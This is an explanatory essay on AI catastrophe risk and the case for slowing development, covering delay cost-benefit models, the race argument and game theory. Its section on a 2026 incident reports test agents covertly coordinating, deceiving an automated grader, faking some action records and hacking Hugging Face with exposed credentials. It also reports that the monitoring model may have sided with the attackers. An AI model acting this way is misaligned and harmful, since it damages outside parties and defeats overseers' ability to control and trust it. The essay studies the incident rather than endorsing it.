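The evolution analogy is weakened by the fact that evolution could not inspect its results or plan ahead, while engineers can test a model, notice an unwanted habit and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that retraining corrects only the behaviour people can see. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that their argument needs a sudden leap in capability, which they do not adequately defend. If AI improves in small steps, engineers can apply what they learn from each model to the next, and no single attempt has to be perfect. Those lessons may be wrong for the next model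 if recursive self-improvement produces a large jump.

A more general objection is that the book infers the danger from systems that nobody has built. Expert opinion does not resolve this objection. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of human extinction. The worry is therefore not confined to a fringe, but these estimates are still guesses about an unprecedented event by people with no track record of forecasting such events. Until recently, supporters of precaution could reply mostly with thought experiments and small laboratory demonstrations, but in 2026 they could point to real incidents.

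### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters as proof. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

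*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent set up a message board in the agents' shared store of software packages by creating folders whose names were messages. Other agents found it, and within hours the group had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they worked together to deceive it. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. "Recruiters" persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

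On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find records there showing how the grader worked. The next day they uploaded malicious datasets and gained the ability to run their own code on the company's servers. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed they recognised the activity as out of bounds. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access the following day.

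The incident is good evidence that control lags behind capability. Nobody told the agents to organise, but they did so across hundreds of separate runs, against their instructions and without their developer noticing. OpenAI later said that agents had already been using improvised message boards during training since May. The incident also shows how much oversight now depends on AI. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

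The incident is much weaker evidence that future systems will try to take power. The agents were trying to get a passing grade. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, but the fakes were small trials, and the reasoning behind such tampering concerned the automated grader, not human overseers. The setting also encouraged bad behaviour, because the agents were taking a hacking test, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about 95% of the attackers were copies of one research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A developer can remove the impossible tasks and isolate the package store.

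Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on the agents having wanted power, though. They argue that a capable system will pursue whatever its training has instilled, past the limits its makers set, and agents that broke into a company for a grade fit that description. How far such agents would go remains uncertain. The terms of the investigation excluded the questions that matter most for predicting how the next model will behave: whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

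### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes estimates of how dangerous its models are. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists reasons for doubt, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

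In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

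Both sides can use this review. Accelerationists can say that an independent and sceptical evaluator looked for catastrophic risk and judged it low, which counts against the view that the models of July 2026 were about to take over. But that reassurance depends on the models' limited capability, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. The review does not show that later models will be dangerous, only that better methods will be needed to tell whether they are. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, according to which Anthropic has dropped its promise to slow down or stop by itself if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

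A second METR review, in November, dealt with the risk that AI would speed up AI research itself. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this, but its best tests were no longer informative because the models scored too close to the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Such a warning may therefore come late, since four months afterwards neither the company nor its evaluator could be sure whether the models had crossed it. Outsiders are in a worse position to judge, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers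 go faster.

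## How do the costs of delay compare with the risks of haste?

Andreessen counts the people who would die waiting for AI's cures, and Yudkowsky and Soares count the people AI might kill. Since both count deaths, one can compare the two cases directly and work out how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to outweigh the deaths it would cause.

### A break-even rule

About 170,000 people die every day. That makes 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion now alive. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would save everyone living when it arrived, that an unsafe one would kill everyone, and that only people alive today count. Let *m* be the yearly death rate, *p* the risk of launching now and *p′* the risk of launching a year from now. If the launch happens now, each person has a chance of 1 − p of surviving. If it happens in a year, each person must first live through the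 year and then through the launch. Waiting is better when

(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

which rearranges to

p − p′ > m(1 − p) / (1 − m)

If the risk now is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.0076 × 0.90 / 0.9924, or about 0.0069. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, from 10% to below 9.3%. The threshold is slightly below the death rate because launching now would have a 10% chance of killing the people who would die during the delay.

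The risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay changes little in percentage points as the starting risk changes, but it varies greatly as a share of that risk. At a starting risk of 50%, the delay has to remove 0.4 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the risk. At 1%, it has to remove three quarters of the risk. Below 0.76%, no one-year delay is worthwhile, even if it makes AI perfectly safe, so someone who thinks the risk is that small can oppose every pause without being reckless.

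A longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. Starting from a 10% risk, the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants would have to remove between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points, and a ten-year delay about 7. A delay of more than roughly 14 years would lose more lives than the launch risked. Barnett's two examples, a ten-point reduction for a one-year delay and a one-point reduction for a ten-year delay, are both far from the break-even point, so they are of little help in judging the proposals people actually make.

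The one-year threshold also depends on the other assumptions. It would fall to about 0.35 points if superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths. It would rise to about 0.8 points if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone and superintelligence would end those dangers. The threshold also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is about 0.07%, gains from a delay that removes only 0.06 points of risk. An American man of 85 has roughly a 10% chance of dying within the year, so he gains nothing from waiting even if the wait removes the whole risk.

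### What extra wealth is worth

The break-even rule ignores prosperity, which Andreessen puts at the centre of his case. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of ending the world. He asks how long a society should run it. The answer is until

v = g / δ

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so *v* is now about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the society should carry on until it is rich enough for *v* to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, and it should switch the AI off at once.

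How long *v* takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume instead that satisfaction has a ceiling. In Jones's main example of this kind, the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

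Jones then considers a one-off gamble. With the same ceiling on satisfaction, 10% growth justifies an extinction risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives keep their value when people already have plenty. Medical progress therefore strengthens the accelerationist case far more than growth does, at least in rich countries. Poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and might reasonably accept more risk for it.

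A limit of 29% doesn't mean that anyone should accept a 29% risk when waiting would reduce it, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for a pause to work on safety. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing was best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten. Counting extinction as worse, as many people do, would lower his limits.

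### Danger in waiting and danger in advancing

Waiting carries its own risk if the world is already in a dangerous state. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from time spent in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from each advance. A world that can engineer pathogens but cannot yet detect them quickly faces state risk every year. Switching on a new kind of AI for the first time carries transition risk.

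Total state risk is the danger at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here *A* is the level of technology, *δ(A)* the yearly risk at that level and *Ȧ* the speed of progress. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total risk, provided that some higher level is safe. If none is, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. Stopping permanently doesn't remove the danger either, since even a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

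Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that a safe level exists because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Risk would rise and later fall, as pollution has in many countries. In their numerical example, civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on how advances interact. If each advance carries the same danger however quickly it follows the last, speed doesn't change the total risk. If several advances at once are more dangerous than the same ones in sequence, going faster adds risk. Precautionary writers believe something close to this about AI. Good safety policy can still make going faster the better choice, for example when one monitoring system covers many experiments at once.

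The case for speed also assumes that all technology accelerates together. It hardly applies to speeding up AI while vaccines and pathogen detection advance at their old pace, which is the imbalance Buterin wants to avoid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their argument assumes sensible policy and is no reason to leave risky technologies unregulated. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is an argument against permanent stagnation but not for maximum speed, because growth above that rate would add risk.

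### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), whose earlier book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

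He then allows for waiting. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *p* is the starting risk, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a safe launch. If the formula gives zero or less, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

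| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rapid safety progress makes a short wait enough, while very slow progress often makes waiting pointless.

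However, Bostrom's death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He uses 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 years left. But people now alive are dying at 0.76% a year, and that rate will rise only as they age. If launching now carries a 10% risk and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes one percentage point. With a 2.5% death rate, a year's delay would have to remove about 2.3 points to be worthwhile, so it is best to launch now. With a 0.76% rate, one point is enough, and the best delay is nearly four years.

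Bostrom says that changing his other assumptions shifts the results without overturning them. This is roughly true when safety work is fast, but not when it is slow. With a 50% starting risk and 1% safety progress a year, the best choice in his first model is to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero, and adding some reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 4.4 years.

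He advises building a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system. That is plausible, but it assumes they can contain the system while they study it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a pause just before deployment would come too late to prevent that kind of failure.

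In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so even people thinking of their own survival can reject Bostrom's conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor to support acceleration and forget how much the calculation leaves out. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people as the right view all things considered, and sees it as one part of a larger moral judgement.

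### Counting future generations

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) did count people not yet born, and it reached a far more cautious conclusion. A delay postpones the settlement of space by a few years out of perhaps billions, whereas extinction prevents it entirely. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the break-even rule, the share of the whole future lost to a year's delay replaces the death rate. If that share is one billionth, a year's delay is worthwhile once it cuts the risk by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

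Someone who cares about all future generations also has to take even a small chance of any other permanent loss very seriously. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or that the body enforcing it could become totalitarian. Future generations' interests favour caution about irreversible mistakes, and a badly designed pause could be one.

Jones found an apparent exception. If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk of extinction above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. But this result again assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. A society that could have the same medicine later, at less risk, would do better to wait.

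Barnett argues that human extinction would not necessarily mean an astronomical loss, because the AI systems that replaced people could settle space instead. He adds that advocates of delay must show that it would permanently improve the far future, not merely postpone a handover to machines. His first argument depends on great confidence that the AI civilisation would be valuable. If there is a one in ten chance that it would be worthless, the expected loss is still a tenth of Bostrom's enormous figure. Barnett's doubts about long-range prediction are harder to answer, although human extinction is one of the few events whose effects would clearly not fade with time.

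People who make decisions about AI may give future generations little weight, whatever philosophers conclude. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. He worried that better safety techniques might not reduce the danger, because such actors would deploy AGI sooner.

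### How much safety does a year buy?

A person can support a delay without counting future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and cares only about people alive today would favor a one-year delay if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a year would lower it. Bostrom's tables cover rates of safety progress from zero to a 99% cut in risk each year, and Jones leaves safety work out of his main model. In online debates, guesses about how much a well-timed pause would lower the risk range from almost nothing to more than ten points, with Barnett near the bottom.

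The available evidence is indirect. Time alone has not made AI safer. Anthropic's risk estimate rose in August 2026, after years of safety research, as its models grew more capable. A delay is therefore likely to help only if it slows capabilities while safety work continues. OpenAI's September halt suggests that even a short stop can be useful when engineers know what to fix. If the halt postponed superintelligence by the full eleven days, it would have needed to lower a 10% risk by only about 0.02 percentage points to justify the delay. It is impossible to say whether it did. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so they could hardly detect a change that small.

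Spending on safety might reduce some of the same risk as a delay without slowing development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight, though this also depends on how effective the spending is.

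All these calculations treat the launch date as one decision for the whole world. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk also depends on market structure and institutions, which affect how developers divide their resources between speed and safety. A company that waits a year while its rivals carry on may reduce the risk very little or not at all.

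## How does the race argument run, step by step?

Because rivals might carry on, people who make the race argument conclude that nobody should slow down. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If we slow down, our rivals will not.
2. They can then catch up with us or pull ahead.
3. Their winning would be worse than the risks of our haste.
4. No agreement could bind them to slow down with us.

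Therefore, slowing down is futile or harmful.

Only the charge of harm needs the third premise. Slowing down could be futile even if the rival were no worse than we are.

The argument also relies on assumptions about the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that advocates of racing expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent people in every cognitive field, to be feasible soon. They also expect whoever controls it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That would give the competition an end point, which competition over GDP lacks. Without a decisive advantage, the losers could catch up later, and losing would be much less frightening.

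### What follows if a premise is false

If rivals would slow down when one side did, that side could start without a treaty, watch the others, and speed up again if none of them followed.

If rivals kept going but needed time to catch up, the leader could still slow down for part of that time. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. The size of the lead limits how long the slowdown can last.

If a rival's victory would be no worse than the risks of haste, we should slow down even alone. That comparison has to include probabilities, because racing doesn't guarantee victory and slowing down doesn't guarantee defeat. Suppose that slowing down raises the chance of a rival's victory by *q* and lowers the total risk of catastrophe by *r*, after allowing for the rival's own carelessness. Let *L* be the loss if the rival wins instead of us, and *C* the loss in a catastrophe. Slowing down alone does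 more harm than good when

q × L > r × C

If slowing down makes a rival's victory 20 percentage points more likely and a catastrophe two points less likely, racing is better only if the rival's victory would be more than a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who dreads Chinese dominance can therefore still favour slowing down if it would remove a lot of risk, and even a person who thinks extinction far worse than dictatorship can favour racing if slowing down would remove hardly any.

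If an agreement could bind rivals, slowing down alone might still be a mistake, but the danger of losing the race would become a reason to negotiate.

### Impossible, unwise or unlikely

People use the race argument to support three conclusions, which they often confuse: that slowing down is impossible, that slowing down alone is unwise, and that slowing down together is unlikely.

The premises cannot show that it is impossible for us to slow down, because they are about what would happen if we did. OpenAI, for example, stopped training its newest models for eleven days. It might be impossible to slow the whole world, but proving that would require showing that some capable rival would always carry on and that no agreement or pressure could stop it.

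It is unwise for one company or country to slow down alone if its rivals would carry on, overtake it and do worse. People who accept this may still want everyone to slow down, as Hassabis's conditional support for a pause shows.

The claim that rivals are unlikely to slow down together is a forecast, and a poor reason not to seek a treaty. Someone who gives a treaty one chance in ten has good reason not to rely on it, but can still want diplomats to try, because an offer to slow down only if others do commits nobody to slowing down alone.

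### Companies and states

The "we" in the argument can be a company or a country, and the premises are not equally plausible for both. Among companies, the claim that rivals could catch up is strong, because the leading laboratories are close in capability. The claim that no agreement could bind them is weak, because Congress can pass laws that bind all the American ones. The claim that a rival's victory would be worse is also hard to accept from every company, because they cannot all be the most responsible.

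No higher authority can enforce a deal between states, and whether a democratic or an authoritarian state wins could matter far more than which of two Californian companies does. But Chinese developers are further behind, and there is less evidence that their government is racing.

Companies sometimes use the state version to defend a race among themselves. A law that slowed every American developer equally would not put any of them behind the others, so a company that opposes the law because of competition has to cite competition from China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the actual race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies. If that is right, Congress could slow most of it. Such a law might still let Chinese companies gain on American ones, so the critic's point does not refute the state version.

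### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave the fullest version of the race argument about states in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his book-length *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

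He expected China to be able to compete by building more and by stealing. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total, and he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal their algorithms.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that broke the treaty could win before the others caught up. He also thinks that any government that understood AI's power well enough to fear it would see just as clearly what it could gain by winning. That is less convincing if the government fears losing control of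 the system, because then it might not expect to get those gains.

Even so, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to slow down. It would build a lead of about two years and use part of it, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer. He favors an agreement with China, but only once America is clearly going to win. America would then offer non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted safety rules. The difficulty is reaching that point, because China would see its defeat coming, and he acknowledges that the losing side might try to sabotage the winner by force.

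His case for racing also relied on a prediction. He thought the United States should assume a full Chinese effort was coming, but he did not say one had begun. In 2024 he was still writing about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI.

### Amodei in January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.

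He considered a Chinese victory especially dangerous because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. If AI did the work of police and soldiers, a dictator would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. But he also worried that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens, and he considered AI companies a danger too.

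Amodei did leave room for "a slight moderation" in speed. Democracies would deny China advanced chips and the machines to make them, which would keep it from catching up for a few years, until it could make its own. They could use that time to build AI more carefully. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, but he suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety.

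He cited the last few years as support for his claim. But hardly anyone with the power to slow AI had tried, so those years show a lack of will and little about what would happen if governments seriously tried. Elsewhere in the essay, he criticises people who treat a theoretical argument about incentives as proof that AI will seek power, but his own prediction about authoritarian states is also largely an argument from incentives. He thought a global agreement against biological weapons might work, because dictatorships do not want mass terrorist attacks either. Presumably they also do not want to lose control of their AI, although an agreement about AI would require them to give up much more. By September, he was calling for a slowdown.

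### Can belief in a race start one?

Rivals' behaviour may depend on ours, but the premise that they will not slow down treats it as fixed. If American officials believe China is racing, they may speed up their own programmes and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials may then conclude that America is seeking dominance and speed up too, which would seem to confirm what the Americans believed.

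*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race, which include neglect of safety and a greater risk of conflict. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, also warned that the arms-race story creates new risks. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article adds that the story could become self-fulfilling.

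Transformer reports one small piece of evidence for this. During a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark cannot show that the American plan changed Chinese policy, but it suggests how that could happen.

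In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because deterrence and offers of cooperation can affect what the opponent does.

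The objection has limits. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have commercial reasons to build better models whatever American politicians say. Talk of a race may also have already persuaded both governments to race. If so, explaining how the race started will not stop it, and each government will want proof before it trusts the other. The objection is therefore most useful while a rival is still deciding whether to race.

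### Who gains from the argument?

Many people who warn about losing to China would profit from the policies they recommend. According to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, Andreessen's firm funded a website opposing a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis when he published it. The fund later reached more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

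*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies use the arms-race story to limit regulation at home and to reduce international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. If so, people who say no agreement could work are helping to make their claim true.

Yet people who profit from the race argument can still be right. Their financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it is not evidence that China would slow down. The argument's promoters also disagree about policy: Anthropic has used rivalry with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere.

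The argument does not depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that a race can arise even when everyone would prefer mutual restraint, if each developer does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. Whether this is true of AI depends on the payoffs, which critics of the race argument dispute.

### Did safety researchers give up too soon?

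In December 2022, three months before the open letter calling for a pause, the AI researcher Katja Grace accused her own community of dismissing the idea of slowing down without much thought (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace, 2022). She described people who had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to stop building dangerous ones. She wanted them to be as ambitious about coordination as they were about design.

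Grace thought they were treating every economic pressure as irresistible and every temporary delay as worthless. She argued that pressures vary in strength and delays in length. An extra year would give safety researchers more time, and public opinion or relations between countries might change during it. This is a good reply to the claim that slowing down is futile because someone will build the technology eventually, but it does not show that a delay would be long enough to matter.

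She also questioned the assumption that coordination requires a world government or a treaty that everyone wants to break. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If building a certain AI would probably kill its builders, good information might be enough to stop most of them. Information works less well if developers think the risk is small or expect a large reward for taking it.

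Even if a rival is certain to race, we may not have a good reason to race too. In one of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and the rival puts everything into speed. If we switch entirely to safety, our chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but the rival still gets half the benefit that our safety work would have given us. On her figures, which include a 7% chance that an unsafe AI causes doom, we should switch, because a certain win for a rival with some safety is better than an even contest in which neither side has any. Grace admits that her models are flawed, and this result holds only if the rival uses our safety work.

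She also objected to the way people use the word "we". If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk by proposing that both slow down. Someone who sees no good option for America should therefore ask what China, or anyone else, could do.

Grace leaned towards trying to slow AI down but said she could go either way on whether any particular attempt was a good idea. She guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown.

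## What does game theory say about racing and restraint?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It suits the race argument, which depends on how rivals would respond if one side slowed down. A game theorist lists the players and their options, gives each player a payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The theorist can then work out which beliefs about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, and how much a government fears one, would make racing sensible, but cannot tell from the mathematics whether those beliefs are true.

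### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think slowing down is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed this game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a lighter sentence whatever the other suspect does, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

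The stag hunt, or trust dilemma, comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter will stay if he trusts the other to stay, but will go after the hare if he has doubts.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a state's worst outcome is to pause while its rival races, and the next worst is for both to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would most like to race while its rival pauses, so it would break an agreement even if it were certain the rival would keep it. A treaty then needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, a state would most like both to pause, so it has no reason to cheat on a rival that is keeping its word. Each side mainly needs proof that the other is complying.

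Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, in effect does too. In Dasdan's account, the race is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, but only if the payoffs meet certain conditions. These positions are compatible because the post accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small enough.

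AI executives' statements do not show which game they are in. Hassabis's willingness to pause if everyone else did fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and so could honestly support a binding pause. To tell the two apart, one would have to know whether the executives would still hold back if their rivals had stopped and nobody could punish them for going on.

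### A simplified example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two equal states are developing superintelligence. Each either races or pauses, which here means going slowly enough to be safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. Each state that races creates an independent 15% chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins, and if both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

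When both race, they avoid catastrophe with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%. Each state's payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36125 − 0.2775C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, or C < 2.33

If the rival races, racing is better when

0.36125 − 0.2775C > −0.15C, or C < 2.83

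When *C* is below about 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. At a *C* of 2, for example, both states race and get about −0.19 each, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. Between 2.33 and 2.83, the game is a stag hunt, in which it is stable for both states to race or for both to pause. Above 2.83, each state should pause even if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

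*C* is the gap in value between losing the race and a catastrophe, divided by the gap between winning and losing. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero and should race, while someone with a *C* of ten should pause, even if no one else does.

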